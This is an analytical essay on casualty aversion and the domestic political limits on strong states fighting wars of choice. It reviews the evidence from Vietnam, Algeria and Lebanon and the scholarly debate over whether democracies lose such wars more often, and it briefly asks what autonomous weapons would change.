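# Casualty aversion and domestic limits on superior military power, and what autonomous forces would change

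## What does it mean to say that public opinion limits strong states?

Casualty aversion is the reluctance of a public, and of the leaders who answer to it, to accept the deaths of their own soldiers in war. Political scientists and military planners use it to explain why states with overwhelming force have given up wars when their armies were undefeated in the field. On this account, public opinion limits such a state because voters become unwilling to accept more deaths, and the government quits before a much weaker enemy does.

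France sent about 400,000 troops to Algeria and broke the nationalist rebels' organisation in Algiers, but by 1962 it had conceded all their original demands, as Mack recounts in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). The United States had about 500,000 troops in Vietnam at the peak but withdrew without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it was fighting for. Israel pulled out of southern Lebanon in 2000, eighteen years after invading, although its army was far stronger than Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that fought the occupation.

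Failures like these famous ones are fairly common. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked at wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. He measured power by multiplying population by armed forces, and he halved the strong side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The weak side still won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and it won more often as time went on. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan counted every use of force abroad since 1945 by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. According to the University of Georgia, where she then worked, they missed their objectives in 39 percent of their conflicts with weaker opponents. Two of those five are China and Russia, so the figure alone doesn't show whether voters had much to do with the failures.

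### The terms

A war of choice is one that a state could decline to fight without endangering its own survival. The abstract of *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* uses the phrase "no direct survival interest at stake", and Mack's reason is that the rebels in Algeria and Vietnam had no means of invading France or the United States. Leaders seldom see their own war this way. Arreguín-Toft explains that Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed that its hold on India depended on the Cape sea route, and that the fate of the whole empire depended on India. Deciding whether a war is one of choice therefore means judging the actual danger, and a government's speeches are poor evidence of that.

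An accountable government is one that voters, a legislature or another body can remove or punish for its decisions. This definition deliberately covers more than democracies. Portugal in the early 1970s was a dictatorship, yet Mack describes serious quarrels within its ruling elite over whether to keep fighting in Africa. Theories differ on why either kind of government would lose a war it has the means to win.

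Friendly casualties are a state's own soldiers killed or wounded, and friendly deaths are only those killed. Researchers measure public reaction to these losses with two different quantities. Casualty sensitivity is how much support for a war falls as friendly casualties rise, estimated from a series of polls. Casualty tolerance is the number of friendly deaths that a survey respondent says would be acceptable to achieve a war's aim. A respondent could name a high number and still turn against the war after the first month of heavy losses.

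The best-known estimate of casualty sensitivity comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who published it in 1971 in an article that Janda, in *Mueller*, excerpts for students. Mueller collected polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and fitted an equation to each war. For Vietnam it reads:

support (in percent) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties)

The logarithm means that each tenfold rise in casualties lowers support by the same amount, here just under 16 percentage points. The equation gives 74 percent support at 1,000 casualties, 59 percent at 10,000, and 43 percent at 100,000. Early casualties therefore reduce support more than the same number of later ones. Mueller thought this was because early losses drive off people who already had misgivings and leave a harder core of supporters. The Korean slope was almost the same, just under 15 points.

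### Why it matters who counts as a casualty

Mueller's example runs up to 100,000 casualties. His count must include the wounded, because the National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* list 58,220 American deaths for the entire war. *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, counts the dead, wounded, missing, and captured. Other researchers count only the dead.

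If every war produced the same number of wounded for each death, switching from casualties to deaths would do little harm, because it would shift the starting point of Mueller's line without changing its slope. But the ratio changes. *The association of state per capita income and military service deaths* gives 2.6 wounded for each American death in Vietnam and 7.5 in Iraq. For the same 4,000 deaths, Mueller's Vietnam equation projects 56 percent support if the wounded are added at the Vietnam ratio and 50 percent if they are added at the Iraq ratio.

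Even the ratio of wounded to killed is uncertain. Goldberg (2018), in *Casualty Rates of US Military Personnel During the Wars in Iraq*, puts the survival rate of wounded soldiers at 86.5 percent in Vietnam and 90.2 percent in Iraq. That is roughly 6.4 wounded survivors for each hostile death in Vietnam and 9.2 in Iraq, a much smaller change than from 2.6 to 7.5. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that some Vietnam totals omit soldiers whose wounds needed no hospital stay. Death counts also vary, depending on whether they include non-hostile deaths. *Death and injury rates of U.S. military personnel in Iraq* (2010) reports more than 3,400 hostile deaths in the first six and a half years and about 800 from disease, accidents and other causes, which are nearly a fifth of the total. Two studies using the same kind of equation can disagree about how a public reacts to losses because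 they count casualties differently.

### The claim as a chain

The statement that public opinion limits strong states packs together three claims, and each of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Losses lower support.
2. Lower support changes policy.
3. Changed policy loses the war.

Lorell and Kelley concluded that public support "inevitably declines with mounting casualties", whatever the interests at stake, and that democracies cannot keep fighting limited wars indefinitely while support falls.

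The claim that losses lower support would be false if support held steady as casualties mounted, or if it fell because of something else that grew alongside them. The second possibility is harder to rule out. Mueller himself pointed out that anything that rises continually during a war, including the number of months elapsed, will correlate reasonably well with falling support. He answered that American casualties came quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, and that the two wars look alike only when support is plotted against the logarithm of casualties. This is a fair point, though it depends on two wars and 47 polls, and other explanations remain possible. Support often begins with a rally effect, a short rise in support for a leader at the start of a war or crisis, so some decline would follow even in a war without losses. People may also take their opinions from elite cues, the signals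 that politicians and other prominent figures send about a war. Or they may be reacting to failure. Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver argue in *Success Matters* that beliefs about a war's likely success matter most to how many deaths Americans will tolerate. Evidence against the claim would be a war in which deaths rose but support held because people thought they were winning, or a nearly bloodless war that lost public support anyway.

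Lorell and Kelley judged that casualties were probably the single most important factor eroding public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, but only "given the length and inconclusiveness" of both wars. That condition matters a great deal, since a long and inconclusive war is already close to a failing one.

The claim that lower support changes policy would be false if governments fought on regardless, or if they changed course because of money, diplomacy or battlefield setbacks that would have moved them anyway. Vietnam provides evidence both ways. Lorell and Kelley interviewed 13 former officials, including Robert McNamara, President Johnson's defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, his secretary of state. They found that worry about casualties and public opinion played little or no role in the pace of the 1965 build-up, when the administration largely ignored the warnings of one adviser,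 George Ball. They concluded that falling support had become decisive by 1968. But the officials were recalling these decisions in the early 1980s, when they already knew how the war had ended, and politicians who have lost a war have some reason to remember that the public forced them to stop.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on who governs. According to an abstract on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women in political science, Koch and Sullivan found that right-wing governments in powerful democracies tend to continue fighting as their approval declines. In *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, Hurley (2026) applies a weaker version of the claim to the 2026 Iran war, which a clear majority of Americans came to oppose. In this version, opinion does not dictate policy but does limit what a president can sustain. This is more plausible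 but also much harder to refute, because almost any decision is compatible with it.

The claim that a change in policy loses the war gets the least attention. It assumes that the government could have won if it had kept fighting. After the Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, Washington for the first time refused its generals more troops. They had asked for about 200,000. Mack treats the refusal as a sign that the war had been lost at home. But if those troops would only have prolonged the stalemate, public opinion determined when the United States lost and had little effect on whether it lost.

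Strong states may lose wars for reasons other than public opinion. Arreguín-Toft accepts that restive publics force withdrawals in some wars, but argues that the strong side gets into that position by choosing the wrong strategy against its opponent's. He adds that the gap in power cannot explain why weak sides have won more often over time, since he holds the gap constant. Sullivan focuses on the strong state's aims. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises her finding that major powers succeeded in 75 percent of interventions whose aims they could achieve by brute force, such as seizing territory, and in under half of those that required the target to comply, such as making another government change its conduct. If failure depends on the aim in this way for governments with and without elections, the public at home explains less than people suppose. The claim that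 public opinion limits strong states would fail if governments that kept public support, or did not need it, lost similar wars at the same rate.

### Two difficulties with the evidence

States choose which wars to enter, so the wars we can observe are not a random sample. This distortion is called a selection effect. A leader who fears the public's reaction to casualties will enter only wars that look short and likely to cause few casualties. The record will then contain few cases of public opinion forcing a retreat, but it would be a mistake to conclude that public opinion has no effect, because fear of it kept the leader out of other wars. Lorell and Kelley expected that a president might forgo an intervention altogether for fear of losing support later, and data on wars that were fought would not include that decision.

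Selection also makes the defeats of major powers more puzzling. *Doctoral Dissertation Research*, Penn State's description of a project led by the political scientist Scott Gartner, points out that major powers usually start these wars and so can pick their targets, which ought to make losing rare. But selection can also make losing more likely, because weak states that care little about an issue may give in to a threat, leaving major powers to fight those that care a great deal.

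Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 1950 one polling organisation asked Americans whether going into Korea had been a mistake, and 39 percent supported the war. Another asked whether the United States had been right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion of South Korea", and 55 percent supported it. Mueller estimated that, across the whole series of Korean War polls, the second wording raised support by about 15 points, as much as a tenfold rise in casualties lowered it. Mystery Pollster (2005), a blog about polling, reported an Iraq war survey in which the share of Americans confident of success ranged from 37 to 64 percent depending on how the question defined success.

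Survey experiments make use of this weakness. The pollster gives respondents, at random, different versions of a scenario. Half may read that 50 soldiers will die in a mission and half that 5,000 will, with every other word the same. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in support can be attributed to the number of deaths. This separates the effect of deaths from the effects of time and failure, which build up together in real wars. But a respondent who reads one paragraph about imaginary deaths is in a very different position from a citizen who has followed a real war for three years.

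### Soldiers, and machines in their place

A war needs the cooperation of soldiers as well as voters. Soldier consent is the willingness to enlist, fight and obey, and no government can use a human army without it. Mack describes its loss in the last years of Vietnam: mutinies, widespread desertion and drug addiction, and the murder of officers who were too eager to send men on dangerous patrols. Some senior US Army officers came to feel they had to get out before morale collapsed completely. Mack blames the kind of war it was, since Americans had fought well in the Second World War, when more was at stake. That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because much else about the army and the country had changed in between. Soldier consent can fail even when a government polls well or the state holds no free elections.

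Planners have long hoped to get around both restraints with equipment. Lorell and Kelley wrote their study alongside a RAND project on unmanned systems for wars in the Third World, and they argued that such systems would give a president more options by risking fewer American lives. A capital-intensive force spends on machines and firepower to expose fewer soldiers to danger. It may use remotely piloted systems, which are uncrewed vehicles or aircraft with weapons operated by a distant human. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Resource-rich actors, meaning states or other bodies with far more money, industry and computing power than their opponents, have the most to gain from buying such equipment.

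If machines take the losses, would public support hold because there are no friendly deaths to lower it, or would it fall anyway because the public was reacting to failure, expense or doubt about the cause? If machines also do the work that soldiers could once refuse to do, whose consent would a resource-rich actor still need to keep fighting?

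## Why would a government answerable to voters lose a war it has the means to win?

A state that loses a war of choice has usually kept most of its strength out of the fighting. Mack calculates that the American force in Vietnam at its 1968 peak was less than a quarter of one percent of the US population. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000, yet it conceded defeat there in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops in the field. Both governments still had men and weapons but decided to stop sending them, and the theories below try to explain that decision.

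### Unequal stakes

The rebels cannot invade the industrial power, but it can occupy their country. Mack argues that the war is therefore total for the rebels, who put survival above everything else, and limited for the industrial power, which will be safe whatever happens.

This difference affects what each side's people will put up with. When Nazi Germany threatened Britain, the parties suspended elections and formed a coalition, and the war had first claim on money and men. Supporters of a limited war have to compete for soldiers, money and attention with everyone else who wants something from the state. The government doesn't see this as a problem at first, because it expects its superior weapons to bring a quick victory, which would cause little trouble at home.

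The stronger side gets into trouble if the rebels refuse open battle and survive. On Mack's account, the rebels should try to provoke it into sending more troops. A bigger force means more deaths and probably higher taxes, inflation and a draft, and people want to know why they should accept this when nobody is threatening them. Killing soldiers and wrecking equipment helps the rebels only if it does this kind of political damage. France committed only 3 percent of its forces in Indochina to Dien Bien Phu, the battle that broke its war effort there, and the United States was paying most of the war's bills. The shock still left the French government politically unable to send more men.

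Commanders who spread their troops out to control territory expose small units to rebel attack, while those who concentrate their troops give up the territory. More troops would solve this but increase opposition to the war at home, and bringing soldiers back to calm the public weakens the army abroad. The dispute over the war also uses up time and political support that the government needs for other things. Eventually the politicians who want to leave prevail.

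Mack denies that democracy is the root cause. Every government has factions that compete for resources, and in his view a dictatorship mainly confines the fight to the elite and hides the costs. Secrecy can have the same effect in a democracy. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam but caused far less controversy, because the press could not enter the battle zones. Mack had finished most of his article when army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in 1974, and he added a note that the new government had dropped its insistence on keeping the African territories. This supported his theory, which also covers governments without voters.

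Mack's other forecast, that Britain was heading out of Northern Ireland too, was wrong. He believed that in both countries the question was "no longer whether to withdraw but rather when and how". The British army kept up its operation there until 2007, nine years after a peace agreement, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. Part of the explanation is in Mack's own argument that settlers whose survival is at stake slow withdrawal, and he counted Ulster's Protestants among them. Britain also lost far fewer soldiers there than France lost in Algeria. A limited war makes division at home possible, but Mack's theory can't be used to predict how much division will force a withdrawal.

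Even if rebels can win only by destroying the strong state's political ability to fight, it follows only that every withdrawal is a political decision, not that a divided public forced it. Mack calls his article a framework for case studies, not a model to test, so it is unfair to treat it as proof.

### Losses suffered and harm inflicted

Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, doubts that unequal stakes can explain who wins. If the side with more to lose had the advantage, he argues, rebels in the ancient world should have done best, because defeat could mean extermination, yet they did very badly. More recently, the Kurds and the Tibetans have suffered at least as much as the Algerians did without winning independence. This objection is stronger against theories about the rebels' determination than against Mack's, which is mainly about what happens inside the strong state.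 But it raises the question of why some strong states can keep fighting when others can't. Merom, unlike Mack, thinks the answer is democracy.

His argument has three components. Instrumental dependence is the state's reliance on society for what it needs to fight, above all soldiers. Normative difference is the gap between what the state demands and what liberal citizens will accept, in both sacrifice and cruelty. Political relevance is the influence those citizens have over policy. Modern democracies lose long wars against insurgents when the state depends heavily on society and its most influential citizens reject what it is doing. These citizens are a minority, usually led by the educated middle class. Merom speaks of a "critical minority mass" that shifts the contest from the battlefield to public debate.

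A government depends more on its public in larger wars. As the economist John Quiggin points out in *Merom review*, the United States could invade Grenada in 1983 using spare capacity in its professional forces, without special funding, and such operations usually end before opposition has time to form. He estimates that the wars Merom has in mind take between 0.5 and 3 percent of national income. Anything larger would require a national effort that the public won't support for a distant insurgency.

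In Merom's theory, a state can win only if its people tolerate some combination of their own soldiers' deaths and violence against others. The less they tolerate of one, the more they must tolerate of the other, though winning a ground war requires some tolerance of both. Merom argues that democracies tolerate too little of both. The public must tolerate more when rebels are better armed or more determined, and he thinks Soviet and Chinese aid had this effect in Vietnam.

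Merom illustrates the trade-off with two colonial wars. Between 1904 and 1907 Germany put down rebellions in Africa with about 18,000 troops and £22 million, and killed perhaps 400,000 people. Britain's war against the Boers, fought to protect the Cape route, took some 449,000 troops and £220 million, and Britain was responsible for about 25,000 deaths. More British soldiers died in that war than Germany had sent to Africa. Merom concedes that strategy can't explain the whole difference, and he is right, since the Boers had modern rifles and artillery.

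This leaves citizens with two separate objections to a war:

- **The expedient objection** concerns the cost to themselves: the aim isn't worth the lives of their own soldiers.
- **The moral objection** concerns the harm to others: the state should not be doing this to the people it is fighting.

A government can weaken the expedient objection by sending fewer soldiers and using more firepower, and democracies already specialise in expensive offensive weapons, as Caverley notes in *Democratic Militarism*. But heavier firepower is usually less discriminating, so it strengthens the moral objection. According to Quiggin, Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, relied on aircraft, artillery and allied Lebanese militias in Lebanon in 1982 because the Israeli public was unlikely to accept heavy losses. When those militias massacred Palestinian refugees at Sabra and Shatila, the protests spread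 well beyond the peace movement.

Governments often respond by lying or suppressing dissent, which creates a further grievance. Merom's examples include the secret American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970. People with no strong view about the war may turn against a government that deceives them about it. Merom's list of the forces at work, quoted in an essay in the Israeli journal Azure, adds "commitment to democratic life" to the other two.

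Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the expedient objection so far as it concerns friendly deaths. It would not remove the moral objection, and could strengthen it if the machines killed more civilians. How much restraint would remain depends on which objection restrained governments in past wars.

Merom's own evidence from Vietnam suggests that policy changed mostly because of expedient objections to the war, not moral ones. Early opponents, among them clergy, academics and many black Americans, protested largely on moral grounds, but policy changed only after the draft began to threaten college students, whom deferments had protected. When President Nixon withdrew troops and the threat receded, the protests weakened, and he was able to continue and even intensify the bombing until the end of the war.

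French opposition to the war in Algeria is harder to explain. Mack thinks its main cause was the burden on the French themselves, since most of them had little sympathy for the rebels. Quiggin sees the army's routine use of torture as the central cause. France sent conscripts throughout the worst years of the war, so both complaints grew together, and the outcome alone can't show which mattered more.

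Mack argues that people judge methods of war more leniently when their own survival is at stake, which would make moral protest more likely in wars of choice. He contrasts the destruction of Dresden, which caused no moral outrage in Britain, with the use of napalm in Vietnam, which caused a great deal in America. If he is right, low stakes contribute to both objections.

### Would more brutality have won?

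Merom's explanation depends on the claim that democracies would have won if they had been as ruthless as other states. He cites conquerors from Athens and Rome to Iraq under Saddam Hussein, and concludes that "brutality pays". Quiggin objects that in most of these cases resistance continued and did the conqueror substantial harm, and that no one can be sure any of the conquests was worth it. East Timor supports Quiggin's objection. Merom himself writes that the Indonesian army was apparently responsible for the deaths of between a quarter and a third of the native population in the late 1970s, yet the territory became independent in 2002.

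Merom and Quiggin are partly answering different questions. Merom asks whether brutality subdues a rebellion, and Quiggin asks whether subduing it benefits the conqueror in the long run. Brutality plainly subdues people sometimes. Athens killed the adult men of Melos and enslaved everyone else. In South-West Africa, the German army drove the Herero people into a desert and sealed off the exits.

However, France was not considering annihilation in Algeria, and the violence it did use seems to have helped the rebels. Mack reports that the early repression gave the militants the mass following they had failed to win on their own. Merom acknowledges this effect but believes that fear outweighs anger beyond a certain level of violence. Nobody knows where that level is, but if it is close to mass killing, a little more violence would not have saved French Algeria.

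Arreguín-Toft, who blames defeat on the strong side's choice of strategy, comes close to Merom on this point. He expects a strong side that systematically violates the laws of war to beat guerrillas, other things being equal, but warns that it risks opposition at home and intervention from abroad. Merom replies that a despot has little to fear from his own people finding out, so the risk depends on the type of government. Reviewing Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2005) took its essence to be that society keeps a democracy from the necessary sacrifice "in both sustained and inflicted casualties". Both think brutality can work on the battlefield, but they disagree about whether generals or citizens decide how much of it a state uses.

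Merom's case is weaker on non-democracies. He writes that they lose small wars mostly for "realist reasons", meaning a lack of usable power. The Soviet Union devastated much of the Afghan countryside in the 1980s and withdrew anyway. Merom could attribute this to American weapons for the rebels, but then Soviet and Chinese weapons might explain a good part of the outcome in Vietnam. If he accepts this kind of explanation for dictatorships, he should also consider it for democracies.

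### How the voters' costs reach the leader

Quiggin thinks Merom's book should be called "How Democracies get out of Bad Wars". He argues that most wars cost more than they bring in, and that a dictator can ignore this because the people pay while he collects the loot and the glory. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that if a state needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who treats the state as his possession loses none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, and can go to war for trivial reasons.

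Kant wanted a republican state, which represents its citizens and separates the power to make laws from the power to carry them out. He considered pure democracy a form of despotism. He argued that citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to bear its burdens, and those same burdens give them a reason to stop one. The argument holds only to the extent that the people who consent to a war also bear its burdens. The Vietnam draft, with its deferments for students, shows how a government can separate those who consent from those who fight.

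Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains leaders' choices by their need to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders keep that support with private rewards, which go only to coalition members, and with public goods such as security or victory in war, which benefit everyone.

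The number of supporters a leader needs determines whether it is cheaper to keep them loyal with private payments or with successful policies. Suppose a leader has $100 million to hand out. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can give each of them $100,000, and they may well stay loyal after a lost war. A president who needs 50 million voters can give each of them only $2, and so has to rely on policies that work, which means a failed war puts the president's support at risk.

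The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will choose their wars more carefully and put more of the state's resources into winning them. The first prediction implies a selection effect. The second seems to contradict Mack, in whose account strong states never mobilise more than a fraction of their power. The theory and Mack can both be right if extra effort helps a leader only when voters care more about victory than about the burden the effort places on them, and in a war of choice they often don't. Fear of failure can also keep a leader fighting, since withdrawal is a failure too and voters may punish it immediately.

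### A simple model

A single inequality brings most of these arguments together. A government fights on if

p × V > M + w × D

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the aim to the government, M is the material cost, D is the number of friendly deaths the government expects, and w is the political weight of one death. V and M are in the same arbitrary units of political value, and w converts deaths into those units. M and D count only future costs, since the government cannot recover money and lives already lost.

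Suppose p is 0.6, V is 100, M is 20 and D is 5,000. The expected value of continuing is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If w is 0.01, the deaths count for 50 and the total with M is 70, so the government quits. If w is 0.002, the deaths count for 10 and the total is 30, so it continues. The army, the enemy and the number of dead are the same in both cases. The government's decision changes at w = 0.008, where the total is exactly 60.

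The theories explain different parts of the inequality. In Mack's limited war, V is low. If national survival were at stake and V were 1,000, the government would fight on at either value of w. Kant and the selectorate theorists explain why w is larger for a government that answers to many voters, and Merom adds that w depends on whose sons are dying. For a leader who fears punishment for withdrawing, the inequality needs an extra term. Suppose admitting defeat would bring a loss of 20, whether it came now or later. Fighting on gives a 0.6 chance of avoiding that loss, which adds 12 to the value of fighting. The total of 72 is enough to keep the government in the war even when w is 0.01.

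The inequality leaves out Merom's moral objection. Including it would require another term, for the political damage the state suffers by killing people, and p would have to depend on how much violence the state uses. More violence might then raise both the chance of success and the political damage. The model also treats w as fixed, although Mueller's logarithmic curve implies that early deaths weigh more than later ones.

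The decision also depends on the chance of success. With w at 0.002, the government continues when that chance is 60 percent but quits once it falls below 30 percent, even if the public minds each death no more than before.

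## Do democracies lose wars of choice more often than other governments?

In wars between states, democracies have won more often than governments that never face an election. This is the opposite of what we would expect if voters made it hard for a government to keep fighting. Reiter and Stam (2010) found in *Democracies at War*, first published in 2002, that democracies win about 80 percent of their wars and do best in the wars they start.

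The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam took their cases from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars since 1815 with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They measured democracy with POLITY, an index from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. They counted each state in a war separately, divided several long wars into phases and left out draws, which gave them 197 cases.

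| Government | Wins when it started the war | Wins when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed regimes | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorships | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

A state that starts a war could usually have stayed out of it, so the wars democracies started are the closest cases in this table to wars of choice. But there are only 15 of them, and if three of the 14 wins had been defeats, the win rate would have been 73 percent.

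### Starting only winnable wars

Reiter and Stam credit a selection effect, which Reiter explains in Ball, Reiter and colleagues (2011), *Exchange on Democracy and Victory*, a debate with two of his critics. Like the selectorate theorists, he expects elected leaders to start wars only when they are very confident of winning, because they would probably lose office after a defeat. An autocrat can hold on to power by repression and so can take more risks. Reiter adds that elected leaders are better informed, because a free press and open debate expose bad plans, and generals promoted on merit can tell a leader unwelcome things without fearing punishment. As an example of the political pressure, he cites President George H. W. Bush, who feared impeachment over the 1991 Gulf War and wrote that he felt relieved when Congress voted for it.

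The inequality p × V > M + w × D applies to starting a war as well as continuing one. If the aim's value V stays at 100, the material cost M at 20 and expected deaths D at 5,000, a leader for whom each death has a political weight w of 0.01 needs a chance of success above 70 percent. A leader for whom w is 0.002 needs a chance above only 30 percent. If each has 100 opportunities for war, with chances of success spread evenly from zero to certainty, the more cautious leader fights about 30 wars and wins 85 percent of them, while the other fights about 70 and wins 65 percent, even though their armies are equally good. Reiter and Stam's leader worries more about defeat than about deaths, but a penalty for losing raises the required chance of success in the same way.

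On this theory, democracies should have a high win rate if voters do restrain their leaders, which is consistent with the claim that democracies have trouble fighting on when a war goes badly. Reiter himself cites research showing that democracies fight significantly shorter wars, and that they win because the wars they start are short. Bennett and Stam similarly argued in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (1998) that a democracy's edge fades as a war drags on.

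Reiter also concedes that leaders who want to avoid public opposition may act covertly, which cuts out the debate that would have exposed a bad plan. He and Stam think this helps explain failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. He also acknowledges that civilian leaders who know little about military affairs may trust their generals too much, and he considers Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon the clearest case.

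### Disputes over the count

Michael Desch, also a political scientist, repeated the count in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) before criticizing it. He first used a method that his colleague David Lake had introduced in 1992, and looked at wars involving any state with a POLITY score of at least 6. Of 31 such wars, three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent. He then compared the two sides' scores in every war, even when neither side was a democracy. After he dropped the draws and the wars with missing or equal scores, the more democratic side had won 36 of 51, or 71 percent.

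Desch thinks these wins prove much less than they seem to, and the Second World War is his main example. Lake counts it as a single democratic victory, but Desch divides it into the Battle of France, the war in Europe from 1941, and the Pacific War. In 1940 Germany had slightly fewer soldiers and people than Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands combined, and about four-fifths of their iron and steel production, yet it defeated them decisively. In the later war in Europe, the democracies won in alliance with the Soviet Union, which Desch thinks deserves much of the credit. Reiter and Stam did divide up the war, but they credited both the United States and Britain with defeating Germany, so a victory that depended heavily on a dictatorship counted as two wins for democracies.

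He also argues that a fair test would exclude wars in which one side had more than twice the other's resources on most measures, unless someone could show that democracy had produced the imbalance. It would also exclude wars in which one side cared far more about the result, and those in which the supposed democracy hardly qualified. He concludes that democracies are neither better nor worse at choosing and fighting wars. Some of the success credited to democracy may come from conditions that go along with it. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* attributes the apparent advantage largely to better human capital, good relations between civilians and soldiers, and a Western cultural background.

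Desch's removal of lopsided wars makes sense for someone asking whether democracies fight better. It makes less sense for wars of choice, where the question is about powerful states that attack weak ones. Reiter replies, in Ball and colleagues, that a leader who attacks because his army is much bigger has chosen well, as the theory predicts. He adds that democracies that start wars still win more often after statistical controls for strategy, terrain, troop quality, industrial strength and allies. This is a good answer to Desch, but it leaves the theory hard to distinguish from the fact that strong states usually beat weak ones. Separating the two would require evidence on whether autocracies of similar strength choose their wars less carefully.

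In a 2008 book, Desch focused on four wars that democracies started and apparently won against the odds: Poland's war with Soviet Russia in 1920, and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982. He argued that Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, was really a dictator, and that it isn't clear who started the war. Reiter answers that the clashes before 1920 were tiny, and that Poland began the real war by invading Ukraine with about 52,000 soldiers. The Polish parliament could dismiss ministers, and one of its committees approved the alliance with Ukrainian forces that preceded the invasion.

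Reiter seems to have the stronger argument about Poland, but the result barely depends on it. Dropping all four wars would leave democracies with 10 wins in the 11 remaining wars they started, or 91 percent. Desch's recoding changes the result only if the four wars count as failures, which would leave democracies with 10 wins out of 15, or 67 percent, not much better than the dictatorships' 60 percent.

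This makes the definition of victory important, and the 1982 Lebanon war shows how much definitions can differ. The Correlates of War data that Desch used list the war as a draw. Reiter counts it as an Israeli win because he follows the convention that the winner is the side that better achieved its military goals by the end of the fighting. That convention leaves out Israel's withdrawal in 2000.

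Reiter defends the convention of judging wars by the military result at the end of a campaign. He argues that long-term benefits are subject to endless political dispute, and that judging by them would also turn many autocratic victories, such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990, into defeats. That is fair when the aim is to compare governments. But theories of public opinion are meant to explain why a government wins its battles and later gives up, and the convention will often miss such cases.

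Draws cause a similar problem. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the advantage of democracies, both as attackers and as targets, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes draws. The gap could then easily be due to chance, but this is not evidence that democracies lose more often. Reiter and Stam counted the American war in Vietnam after the 1965 escalation as a draw and left it out, so the most famous case of a democracy failing in a war of choice did not lower the 93 percent.

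Alexander Downes also used Vietnam to question the theory's account of how leaders decide. President Johnson's top officials knew in 1965 that escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate, but they escalated anyway. According to Downes, domestic politics encouraged escalation, because Johnson feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and ruin his Great Society social reforms. Downes doesn't claim that such cases are common. Reiter treats Vietnam as a possible exception, a war that a democracy arguably started with only moderate confidence of winning, but argues that his theory can explain why.

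Vietnam shows that accountability to voters doesn't always keep leaders out of war. A leader who expects voters to punish him for abandoning an ally may start a war he expects to go badly.

### Wars against insurgents

Desch's list of wars since 1815 leaves out France's wars in Algeria and Indochina and Britain's war against the Boers. The Correlates of War project lists wars between states separately from wars against colonies and rebels, so the studies that show democracies winning exclude most of the wars that made people think democracies were weak.

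Jason Lyall's *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) tested the claim on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Lyall argued that most earlier work looked only at democracies, as Merom did with France, Israel and the United States, and so could not show whether autocracies do any better. He also argued that it ignored that democracies and autocracies tend to fight different wars. Democracies usually fight insurgents as foreign occupiers, in wars of choice, while most autocracies face rebellions at home.

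Suppose, as an invented example, that whether or not they hold elections, foreign occupiers lose 60 percent of their wars against insurgents and governments fighting at home lose 20 percent. If democracies are the occupiers in 80 of their 100 wars and autocracies in 20 of theirs, democracies will lose 52 wars and autocracies 28. A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that elections cause defeat, although they have no effect in this example.

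Lyall matched democracies' wars with autocracies' wars that resembled them in other respects, such as whether the government was an occupier, and compared the results. Matching works like an experiment in which the two groups differ only in their type of government, except that researchers can match wars only on things that someone has measured. After matching, Lyall found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

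Autocracies seem to do about as badly as democracies in wars of choice. Lyall and Wilson also found, in *Rage Against the Machines*, that occupying states are more likely to lose. This suggests, as Mack argued, that the kind of war matters more than the kind of government.

Lyall's result is still compatible with restraint by voters. Democracies might choose better wars, which would raise their win rate, and give up sooner, which would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out. Matching can't rule this out, because no data set records how likely a leader privately thought victory was. However, Lyall also found that democracies' wars were no shorter, which counts against the idea that they gave up sooner. They may instead have stayed in hopeless wars as long as autocracies did, but sent fewer soldiers.

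### Strategies and aims

Any explanation of why strong states lose also has to account for why they lose more often than they used to. Arreguín-Toft divided his unequal wars into four periods of about fifty years. The weak side won about 12 percent of those that began between 1800 and 1849, and 55 percent of those that began after 1950. He prefers to explain the trend by strategy. More of the strong states were democracies by the last period, but Lyall's matching casts doubt on this as the explanation.

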